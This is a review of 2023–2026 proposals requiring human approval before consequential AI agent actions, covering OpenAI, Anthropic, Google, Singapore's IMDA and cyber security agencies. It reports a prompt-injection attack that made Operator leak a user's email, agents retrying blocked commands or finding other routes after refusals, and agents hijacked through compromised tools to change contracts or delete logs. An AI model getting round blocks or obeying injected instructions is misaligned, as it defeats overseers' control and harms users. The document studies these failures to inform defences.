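# Governance proposals for human approval of consequential AI agent actions, 2023–2026

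## AI agents, their actions and the idea of an approval requirement

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools that read or change other systems. An agent can send a letter, for example, while a chatbot only drafts it for the user to send. Since 2023, AI developers, governments and standards bodies have proposed that agents take routine steps freely but get a person's confirmation before steps that are consequential, hard to undo or directed at the outside world. Such a rule is called an approval requirement. The proposals largely share this idea but differ on which actions should require confirmation.

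### Agents, tools and actions

Suppose an employee at a small company asks an AI agent to settle this month's supplier invoices. The agent opens a shared folder, reads the invoices and compares each one with the matching order. One total is too high, so the agent emails the supplier to ask why and pays the rest through the company's bank. Nobody specified these steps in advance. The agent's underlying model derived them from the request, and on another day it might pay the disputed invoice first and query it afterwards.

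The model only produces output such as text. Tools, here a file reader, an email account and a connection to the bank, turn that output into effects. Each use of a tool is an action. To make a payment, the model outputs a request naming the tool, the recipient and the amount, and ordinary software around the model executes it. Under an approval requirement, the software holds the request before executing it and checks it against a rule. If the rule applies, a person reviews the request and approves, rejects or changes it before any money moves. The software then returns the result or the refusal to the model, which uses it to choose its next step.

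There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations deploying agents, starts from features that most agents share. They plan, decide and act over several steps, with some independence, towards a goal that a user sets. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, draws no clear line between agents and other AI systems and treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can reach harder goals, work in more complex environments, adapt better to surprises and operate more reliably without supervision. China's policy on agents, in the translation that Sinocism published, lists perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Execution matters most for approval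 requirements because a person approves actions, so a workable rule needs a clear definition of an action far more than one of an agent.

That notion is easy to apply when an agent has separate tools. The office agent's bank connection only makes payments, so a rule can apply to that connection. Other agents use a computer as a person would, by scrolling, clicking and typing. IMDA notes that this significantly increases what they can access and do. It also makes approval harder to design, because someone has to write a rule that distinguishes a click that releases a payment from one that turns a page.

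Developers can also put the approval rule in the agent's instructions ("ask before you pay"), but the rule then works only if the model follows it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant used through chat apps, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

### What an agent can do and how far it acts alone

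Two agents built on the same model can have very different powers. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its action-space, which depends on the agent's tools and its permissions for using them. An agent has a larger action-space if it can write to a database rather than only read it, or if it can reach other companies' systems rather than being confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where its actions affect nothing else. Action-space is distinct from autonomy, which is the degree to which an agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal.

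If the office agent can only read invoices but sorts them all night unsupervised, it has a tiny action-space and high autonomy. If it is then connected to the bank but a clerk must confirm every step, its action-space is much larger and its autonomy is low. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw the same contrast in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously without supervision. They use "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can make even a highly capable agent consult its user before each action.

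The two definitions of autonomy differ slightly. Feng and colleagues define it only by how far the agent is designed to work without its user. IMDA also considers the agent's instructions, so an agent bound to a detailed operating procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement. An office agent that follows a fixed payment script and never consults anyone would therefore be highly autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition, but much less so under IMDA's. The difference matters because it shows that a company can make an agent more predictable without adding any approvals.

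Human approval is one of three kinds of control that IMDA considers most relevant to agents. Access controls limit what the agent can see, use or change. Guardrails monitor and constrain its behaviour, for instance by detecting an unsafe instruction. Human approval still allows the agent to perform an action, but only after a person has agreed to it.

### Four degrees of human involvement

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user. An operator plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and states preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent cannot continue alone because it has failed, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs but can control the agent only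 through an emergency off-switch.

IMDA adapted these five roles into four degrees of involvement, which are closer to a scale of how often a person must give approval.

| Degree of involvement | When a person must approve | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | A clerk confirms even the opening of a file |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | The agent reads and compares invoices freely, and stops before each payment |
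| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | The agent pays $200 for paper, and stops at $20,000 for a machine |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | The agent pays everything, and the clerk checks the log |

IMDA's scale has no separate level for the consultant. This makes sense if the scale measures approval, because a consultant can give feedback on a plan without approving it.

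Action-tiered approval, in which the rule varies with the action, belongs to the two middle degrees, between a person approving every action and approving none. Someone has to decide which actions need confirmation, and the words "significant" and "critical" do not settle which ones do. Feng and colleagues list among their open questions the problem that an agent instructed to seek approval before consequential actions may still fail to recognise which actions are consequential.

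A person is commonly said to be "in the loop" if they must confirm an action before the agent takes it, and "on the loop" if they watch the agent and can intervene. Under a tiered rule, the same clerk can be in the loop for payments and on the loop for everything the agent reads.

The "user" in the essay's scale may be another AI agent, whereas an approval requirement, as the term is used here, requires a person's approval. Feng and colleagues also doubt that moving the user from observer to approver always makes an agent much safer. They judge that an agent that can earn revenue on its own poses similar risks to one that can do so after a simple approval from its user, and an approval that anyone would give without looking does little to reduce those risks.

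### Triggers and tiers

A trigger is the property of an action that makes the approval requirement apply. It might be the size of the possible loss, the difficulty of undoing the effect, or the fact that the action reaches someone outside the company. A tier is a class of actions that share one rule. A simple scheme has three tiers: actions the agent may take freely, actions it must ask about first, and actions it may never take. The office agent might read invoices freely, ask before paying them, and be unable to change the bank details on file for a supplier, since a false change would send every later payment to the wrong account.

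Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, built a scheme of this kind for its own IT support, and IMDA includes it as a case study. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, by proposing a fix and adjusting it until the employee who asked is satisfied. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as updates to the chart of accounts, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must sign off before anything executes. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releasing software into live use.

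The "fully automated" tier at Dayos still includes a confirmation, but it comes from the employee with the problem, not an engineer. Fixed tiers also leave some judgement to the agent, which assesses how urgent and complex each incoming ticket is. If it misreads a ticket, it could presumably apply the wrong rule. The case study illustrates the design well but is weak evidence that the design works, since it reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rate for any tier.

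Blanket approval, where a person confirms every action, removes the need to decide which actions require approval. But Shavit and colleagues point out that people who must approve many decisions have less time to consider each one. This leads to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests multiply. IMDA regards continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale.

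A flat ban prohibits an agent from taking an action even if someone confirms it during the task. Shavit and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to ban agents from controlling weapons. They also note that an agent can get around a restriction by persuading someone else to do what it may not do itself. For example, an office agent without access to the bank could cause a payment without breaking any rule by emailing the bookkeeper that an invoice is correct and urgent. An approval requirement that covers payments but not email can be bypassed in the same way.

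After-the-fact review lets the agent act and gives a person a record to check later. Shavit and colleagues consider this a lighter measure than approval because it lets users see a wider range of actions without slowing the system much. They add that actions subject only to later review should be easier to reverse than those that require approval. For example, a misfiled invoice can be corrected days later, but a payment to a fraudster needs to be caught sooner.

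Two other mechanisms change when a person consents. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents "time out" periodically, whatever they are doing, until a human reviews and reauthorises them. Under a standing authorisation, a person permits a class of actions in advance within stated limits, such as payments of up to $500 to suppliers already on file. Nobody reviews the individual payments, so the protection depends on how well the limits are set.

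### The main documents

Any of several parties can impose an approval requirement. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, the deployer who builds and operates a system around the model, and the user who sets it a goal. They imagine an assistant that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The deployer could have blocked actions without explicit approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Later proposals address different parties, so the audience of each matters as well as its date.

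OpenAI published the paper in December 2023, when its authors thought systems such as GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. The technical documents from 2025 include the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) and a new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that agents use to communicate with tools.

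Governments followed in 2026. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) dates the first version of Singapore's framework to January and contrasts its bottom-up approach with China's top-down one. Four documents followed within three weeks in May. The first was the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced with five other agencies (CISA, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so human approval is an additional safeguard on work that is already restricted. A week later, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI described the controls on its own coding agent,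 according to AI Productivity's *How OpenAI Runs Codex Safely Inside Its Own Engineering Org*. Singapore's revised framework came last and drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

In July 2026, TC260, China's national committee for information security standards, issued practical guidance (USITO, *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*). It then released two drafts for comment until 12 August (USITO, *Call for Comments*, 2026). Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on its use of technology, also addressed agents that year.

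| Date | Issuer | Document | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | White paper by Shavit and colleagues | Model developers, deployers and users |
| June 2025 | University of Washington researchers | Essay by Feng and colleagues | Agent developers |
| October 2025 | China Software Industry Association | Standard on the security of agents' actions | The Chinese software industry |
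| November 2025 | MCP project, begun at Anthropic | MCP specification, version of 25 November | Developers connecting agents to tools |
| January 2026 | IMDA, Singapore | Framework for agentic AI, first version | Organisations deploying agents |
| 1 May 2026 | Six cyber security agencies from five countries | Joint guidance on adopting agentic AI | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
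| 8 May 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies | Implementation Opinions on agents | Public authorities, and firms developing or deploying agents |
| 8 May 2026 | OpenAI | Post on running its coding agent, Codex | Describes OpenAI's own engineering organisation |
| 20 May 2026 | IMDA, Singapore | Framework for agentic AI, version 1.5 | Organisations deploying agents |
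| 1 July 2026 | TC260, China | Security guidelines for deploying and using agents | Individuals and organisations using agents |
| 29 July 2026 | TC260, China | Drafts on AI browsers and on interaction between agents | Providers of browsers, agents and tools |
| 2026 | Digital Transformation Agency, Australia | Guidance on AI agents | Australian government agencies |

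## Consequential actions: OpenAI's 2023 proposal and developers' later confirmation rules

In OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues propose that the need for human approval depend on how much a mistake would matter. Their reasoning takes up little more than a paragraph. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since written similar rules for their own models and products, and OpenAI has published tests of how often its models stop to ask. These tests are useful evidence that a developer can train an agent to follow such a rule, but they don't measure how well people answer the agent's questions.

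### The argument for authorisation

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Agents make mistakes at some rate.
2. Some actions matter so much that even a small chance of a mistake is too high.
3. A person who looks at an action beforehand can catch a mistake.
4. So an agent should take such an action only after the user has authorised it.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts a large, irreversible financial transaction on its own. Both size and irreversibility matter, because a large payment that the bank will return on request is only a nuisance, and most companies can absorb an irreversible payment of $3. Since the example has both properties, it leaves open whether either one alone should trigger approval.

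An agent's errors accumulate over a long task, which strengthens the premise about mistakes. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, an agent will complete all fifty steps of a task correctly only about 61% of the time. Testing could in principle show which steps are unreliable, and the paper recommends starting with high-risk actions, such as financial transactions, if there are too many steps to test. But an agent that succeeds at separate steps may still fail to combine them correctly, and no test covers every situation it will meet. The paper predicts that deployers and users will rely more on human approval while testing remains this immature. Approval therefore partly makes up for not knowing how reliable the agent is, which suggests that some approval requirements could be dropped as the evidence improves.

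The premise about people is the weakest of the three. A clerk who sees only a supplier's name and an amount cannot tell that the invoice doesn't match the order. According to Shavit and colleagues, a key challenge is giving users enough context to understand what they are approving. They also note, citing Crootof and colleagues, that a human in the loop can serve purposes other than reliability, such as assigning liability or preserving human dignity. Someone who wants a named person to answer for a decision may want human approval even if that person rarely catches errors.

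The paper proposes bans and periodic time-outs to supplement approval. Time-outs deal with agents that run longer than anyone intended, which reviewers approving single actions might miss if every action looked harmless. Both measures make the agent less useful, so deployers have to weigh that loss against the harm prevented.

Default behaviour can also reduce how often an agent needs approval. Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent without specific instructions should choose the least disruptive way to reach its goal, assume that users would rather it did not spend their money, and ask when it is unsure what they want. Asking what a user wants is different from asking for approval. An agent may need permission to make a payment even when it is certain of the user's goal, and it may be unsure which of two files to open when the choice doesn't matter.

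"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" leaves open how the need for approval should depend on a model's measured reliability, and whether some steps, such as forming a legal contract, should always require it. It also doesn't settle how to keep reviewers of consequential actions from becoming a "rubber stamp", though it mentions minimum review times as a possibility. Another open question is how deployers should test whether an agent obeys the limits set for it. OpenAI has since published more on this question than on the others.

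### When a review is worth its cost

A simple model shows why the argument leads to tiers and not to approval of everything. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *q* × *L*. It is worth doing when

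*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 1% of the office agent's payments are wrong, that each wrong payment would lose $5,000, and that each review costs $2 of the clerk's time. If the clerk notices 60% of the wrong payments, a review saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30 on average, which is more than it costs. If the clerk clicks through the requests and notices only 3% of the wrong payments, a review saves $1.50 on average, which is less than it costs.

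| Loss if the payment is wrong | Average saving if the clerk notices 60% of errors | Average saving if the clerk notices 3% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.60 | $0.03 |
| $1,000 | $6 | $0.30 |
| $5,000 | $30 | $1.50 |
| $50,000 | $300 | $15 |

With the attentive clerk, reviews save more than they cost once a wrong payment would lose more than about $333, so the company should let the agent make smaller payments freely and have it ask about larger ones. With the inattentive clerk, the threshold is about $6,667. The threshold also rises when the agent makes fewer errors. If only 0.1% of payments were wrong, it would be about $3,333 even with the attentive clerk. One answer to the paper's question about reliability is therefore to raise the amount that triggers approval as the agent's measured error rate falls.

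The model also allows for actions that the agent should never take. Some risk remains after review because even the attentive clerk misses 40% of the errors. For a payment that could lose $5 million, the average remaining loss is $20,000. If delegating that payment would save the company only ten minutes of work, a person should handle it instead. The model accounts for reversibility through *L*. If someone can correct a misfiled invoice in five minutes, the loss is five minutes' pay, however important the invoice.

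The figures are averages, which are a poor guide for a company that one bad payment would bankrupt. "Even a small chance" is better read as a refusal to take that kind of risk than as a calculation of expected savings. The model also treats *q* as fixed, but approval fatigue would lower it. Asking about a trivial action can therefore worsen the review of a serious one, in addition to taking time.

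### OpenAI's rule for Operator

Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, was an agent that could use a web browser to order groceries or buy event tickets. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the product, describes how OpenAI decided when the agent should stop. Staff listed the goals a user might set and the steps the agent might take towards them, then sorted both by how much harm could follow, to the user or anyone else, and how easily someone could reverse it.

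In OpenAI's example, an agent buying shoes searches for a pair, goes to the retailer's checkout page and completes the purchase. The safeguards apply to the last step because only that step can leave the user with the wrong pair. OpenAI also required confirmation for actions such as sending emails and deleting calendar events. It trained Operator to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks, because it judged them too risky even with confirmation.

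Operator also had a "watch mode" for sites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services. In this mode, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This kept a person on the loop without requiring them to confirm each click.

The rule OpenAI gave the model is much simpler than the analysis behind it. The company aimed to have Operator ask before finalising "actions that affect the state of the world". This trigger doesn't depend on an action's severity or how easily it can be reversed, so it covers a $5 purchase as well as a $5,000 one. The cost model suggests why this may still be sensible for a consumer product. In a test on 100 realistic prompts without any safeguards, the model made five errors that were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. If each prompt counts as one action, the user notices 60% of errors, and a few seconds of the user's attention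 are worth ten cents, confirmation is worthwhile when an error would lose more than about $3.30. Asking about nearly every purchase therefore loses little when errors are common and confirmation takes only a few seconds.

OpenAI did not publish Operator's instructions, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, as Willison (2025) reported. According to a fuller version posted online as *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, the agent had to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with "external side effects". These included purchases, deletions, edited data, appointments, messages, account management and moved files. Intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, needed no confirmation. If the copy is accurate, OpenAI used "external" broadly enough to include moving a file within the user's own storage.

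Asking for approval only at the final step reduces the number of questions, but the agent may do something important before then. In an attack that Willison described, Operator went to a website where the user was already logged in, picked up the user's private email address and leaked it by typing it into a text box on another page. If a page transmits text as the agent types, the information is sent before the agent reaches the final step and asks for approval.

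The white paper by Shavit and colleagues expressly left aside how to stop attackers from hijacking agents. OpenAI later treated confirmations as one defence against prompt injection, in which malicious instructions on a web page or in an email redirect the agent. An attacker can choose the action and make it look routine, so the user may be much less likely to notice it than the agent's own mistake.

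### The same rule in other words

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, combining Operator's browser with research tools and a terminal for running code. OpenAI has since marked its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. The company has described the actions that require confirmation in different ways. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* quotes OpenAI as promising that the agent would request permission before actions with "real-world consequences". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) kept the phrase about the state of the world. As of September 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* referred to confirmations for "high-impact actions".

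| Where OpenAI used the wording | Trigger | Does the size of the effect matter? |
|---|---|---|
| System cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Actions that "affect the state of the world" | No |
| Operator's instructions, as extracted, 2025 | Final step of a task with "external side effects" | No |
| ChatGPT agent launch, July 2025 | Actions with "real-world consequences" | Not on a literal reading |
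| ChatGPT agent help page, September 2026 | "High-impact actions" | Yes |

Taken literally, the wordings differ on whether a cheap purchase or a trivial email requires confirmation. Buying printer paper, for example, changes the state of the world but hardly has a high impact. OpenAI may apply a single policy in practice, since it uses purchases and emails as its standard examples throughout. Even so, a user who reads only the help page would expect fewer confirmation requests than one who reads the system card.

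### How often the agents asked

OpenAI's main test of the rule measures recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the model asked for it. The company tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and the model's average recall was 92%. Recall does not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

The test on 100 prompts illustrates the kinds of errors the confirmations were meant to catch. The unprotected model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. The reminder is the most troubling because it might harm the user's health, yet a trigger based on price would have missed it, since setting a reminder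 costs nothing.

OpenAI reports that its mitigations, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That figure is hard to accept as stated. If confirmations were the only safeguard and the model asked for them 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were shown to achieve a 90% reduction. Other safeguards contributed something, and the two figures may come from different sets of tasks, but the estimate still seems to depend on very attentive users. The recall test did not measure user attention.

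In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on its o3 reasoning model and reran the same confirmation test (OpenAI, 2025). Recall rose from 92% to 94%, and the new model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% in July, which OpenAI calls an underestimate because many recorded failures were errors in the evaluation itself. The ChatGPT agent report also lists the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%, each slightly lower than in its own report, so differences of one or two points between these products mean little.

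ChatGPT agent did much better on what OpenAI calls critical actions. It asked for confirmation in 100% of the test cases that involved completing a financial transaction or changing who could access a document, and in 99.9% of those that involved a high-stakes message. This fits the white paper's proposal, because most of the misses involved actions that matter less. The model was less dependable at refusing outright. It declined 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for the two Operator models. When the agent fails to refuse a transfer, it may still ask the user to approve something it should never have prepared.

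### Confirmation policies in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had partly separated the confirmation rule from the model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says OpenAI trains its models to follow two policies when they use a computer, one from OpenAI for high-risk actions and one on confirmations that an application's developer can write. OpenAI can change its own policy quickly if a problem appears. Developers can require more or fewer confirmations to suit the application, so a company building a payment agent could in principle set its own threshold.

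The scores hardly changed across seven models, from GPT-5.2 to the three versions of GPT-5.6. Scores for general confirmations stayed between 0.91 and 0.94, and those for financial transactions and high-stakes communication stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three versions, scored 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. The general score is about the same as Operator's in January 2025, though OpenAI may have used a different test then. The models became far more capable over that period, so greater capability alone did not raise the general score much.

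A different test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured how often the agent did something unintended, first without the confirmation policy and then with it. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, but left a safe way to finish each one.

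| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leaving without authorisation | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

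The policy cut Sol's unintended outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. The overall improvement for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was only 0.4 percentage points. This fits the cost model, in which a review is worth less when the agent errs less often. The policy is still useful for Astra, because it cut unauthorised transactions by more than a third.

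Sol had high recall in the confirmation test, asking before 98% of financial transactions, but it still made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% in the harder test, even with the policy in place. These figures are compatible because the two tests use different tasks. An agent may reliably ask before an obvious purchase but still make mistakes when it is unclear which account to use or how far its permission extends.

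In Astra's case, data leaks barely changed under the policy, and the small rise from 4.3% to 4.5% may be noise. Unlike a purchase, which has a recognisable last step, a leak can happen through an attachment, a form or a shared folder while the agent is doing something the user approved. The same difficulty appeared in the attack on Operator.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced "dots", agents based on Astra that run continuously, take on recurring work and follow up by text message, email and other channels. It wrote a separate policy for them. Testers whom OpenAI asked to attack the system found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation, so the company changed the policy. It reports that the changes fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission. The revised policy can therefore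 override a user's blanket consent, at least for some disclosures. The 2023 argument relies on the user to authorise actions and does not cover who should decide when the user would rather not.

Continuous work also makes it harder for an agent to tell what the user has already authorised. In another test, OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks whose limits changed, often without notice, so the agent had to infer the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. When the number of tasks between the first and last rose from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach of scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. By contrast, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where OpenAI explicitly changed a permission during a single task.

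OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model, rather than a person, assesses certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it judges unsafe. This spares the user some questions, but it is automated monitoring, not an approval requirement in the sense used here. OpenAI also tested what happens after a refusal. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was instead a warning from the software environment, such as a denial of access, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the usual safeguards, but the findings support a concern in the 2023 paper that an agent may respond to a blocked action by achieving the same result another way.

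### General principles for models, and rules outside them

Developers have written general principles for actions that no one anticipated in the product rules. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). Under its rule on the scope of autonomy, the model should keep to what the user or developer has agreed, including which side effects are acceptable and when to pause for approval. The parties therefore decide when approval is needed, and can do so through a standing authorisation.

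OpenAI returned to the point in March 2026 in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains that an agent often has to fill in details its instructions leave out, and that it should do so while carefully controlling "real-world side effects". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the most recent update, on 18 August 2026, mainly concerns teenagers, false premises in users' questions and clarity about what the model can do, so the approach to side effects appears to stand.

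In its August 2025 framework for agents, Anthropic calls for human control, especially before high-stakes decisions. It gives the example of an agent that manages a company's expenses and finds that the company spends too much on software subscriptions. Someone would probably want to give approval before the agent cancelled or downgraded a subscription. The sums might be small, but a cancelled service could disrupt people who depend on it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can by default read files freely but must ask before changing them, and users can grant lasting permission for routine changes they trust it to make. This standing authorisation lets users move an action from one tier to another as they gain experience.

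The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is closer to the reasoning of the cost model. Under it, Claude should take special care with potentially destructive actions, because the moment just before one is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The constitution also notes that waiting for a person can waste a great deal of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking someone a question while it continues or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. An agent that chooses a reversible route reduces *L* and may not need to ask at all.

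In Google's 2025 paper on secure agents, Díaz, Kern and Olive call for a person's confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting a large amount of data, authorising a significant payment or changing security settings. Either condition is enough, whereas the example in the 2023 paper was a transaction both large and irreversible. A changed security setting may take only seconds to undo, but an attacker could exploit it in that time. Like IMDA, Google does not want to depend on the model's judgement alone, so it proposes fixed rules in software outside the model that can allow an action, block it or hold it for the user. These rules protect only against actions that their writers anticipated.

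## Actions with a high cost of error: guidance from cyber security agencies and the Australian government

The confirmation rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly guard against an agent's own mistakes. Cyber security agencies worry at least as much about an attacker taking control of an agent and using its access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on 1 May 2026, "Careful adoption of agentic AI services", which recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high". Error here has to cover harmful actions induced by an attacker as well as the agent's own bad decisions.

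### The trigger and its examples

The six agencies give three examples of such actions: system resets, network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. A reset interrupts a service, which can be serious in a hospital even if the interruption lasts only ten minutes. Nobody can reliably retrieve data that has left the network, and a deleted record may be lost permanently if there is no backup. None of the examples concerns money, although several of the guidance's scenarios include payments.

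The agencies don't say how high the cost of an error must be. Nearby recommendations refer to "high impact" actions and to actions that are difficult to reverse. Singapore's framework develops the reversibility test further. Each organisation is supposed to classify its agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the cost model above, impact and reversibility determine the loss *L*, and likelihood is *p*. That calculation doesn't hold if an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker will choose the most damaging action, however rarely the agent would have taken it by mistake. A low error rate in testing is therefore a poor reason to drop an approval requirement that also guards against attack.

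Network egress is the broadest of the examples. Read literally, it covers every web search and every email to a supplier, so requiring approval for all of it would come close to requiring approval for everything. A workable rule might let data go to listed destinations and hold everything else. The agencies already recommend approved lists for the tools an agent may use, and the same method would work for destinations. Software at the edge of the network can detect egress without having to infer the agent's purpose, which is an advantage over the purchases and messages in OpenAI's rules. That helps with leaks, which often lack a recognisable final step. The rule would not, however, stop an attacker from sending data to a listed destination.

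The agencies want organisations to quarantine any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Under the quarantine rule, the patch could go ahead, but the deletion would wait for a person's approval.

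The rule helps only if someone other than the insider gives the approval. In OpenAI's products, the user confirms the agent's actions, which makes sense when the risk is that the agent has misunderstood the user. In this case, the user is the attacker and would confirm the action. The guidance requires approval by "a human" and leaves the organisation to choose a suitable person.

### Who decides which actions qualify

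The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. By contrast, OpenAI trained Operator to recognise which actions needed confirmation, so the control depended partly on the model's judgement. The agencies have reason to avoid relying on that judgement, since they warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

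They also recommend that agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer by default when a situation is uncertain. Often the agent itself will have to recognise the uncertainty. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent may add stops to its designers' list but may not remove any.

Later British advice is less strict about where the approval rule is placed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a co-author of the joint guidance, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that, under the interim advice, an agent's instructions should make clear when it must stop and seek approval. People still write the rule, but as with any rule in a prompt, the agent may not follow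 it unless other software enforces it.

For "moderate stakes" actions, the joint guidance proposes approval by several agents. High-stakes actions also need a person's approval. Agreement among agents is not an approval requirement in the sense used here, though it could catch some errors with little effort. If each of two checking agents misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, only 16% get past both. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, up to 40% get past. Approval by agents alone is better suited to catching ordinary mistakes than attacks, because a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents, as the guidance warns in its discussion of rogue agents.

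### The procurement agent

The guidance's first scenario resembles the office agent that pays supplier invoices. An organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can use the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

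Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its greater rights on their behalf. Suppose the organisation had required a manager to approve every payment and contract change. The table compares the likely effect of that rule with the effects of other measures in the guidance.

| Part of the scenario | Effect of the approval requirement | Other measures the agencies recommend |
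|---|---|---|
| The agent has more access than it needs | None | Minimum privileges, with a fresh check at each request |
| An attacker compromises a connected tool | None | Verification of outside components |
| The attacker changes a contract | The manager can refuse | Separate roles for reading and acting |
| The attacker approves a payment | The manager can refuse | Credentials issued only when an action needs them |
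| Other agents trust the agent's outputs | None | Strict controls on handoffs between agents |
| The logs look legitimate | The log also shows who approved the action | Independent monitoring that cross-checks the logs |

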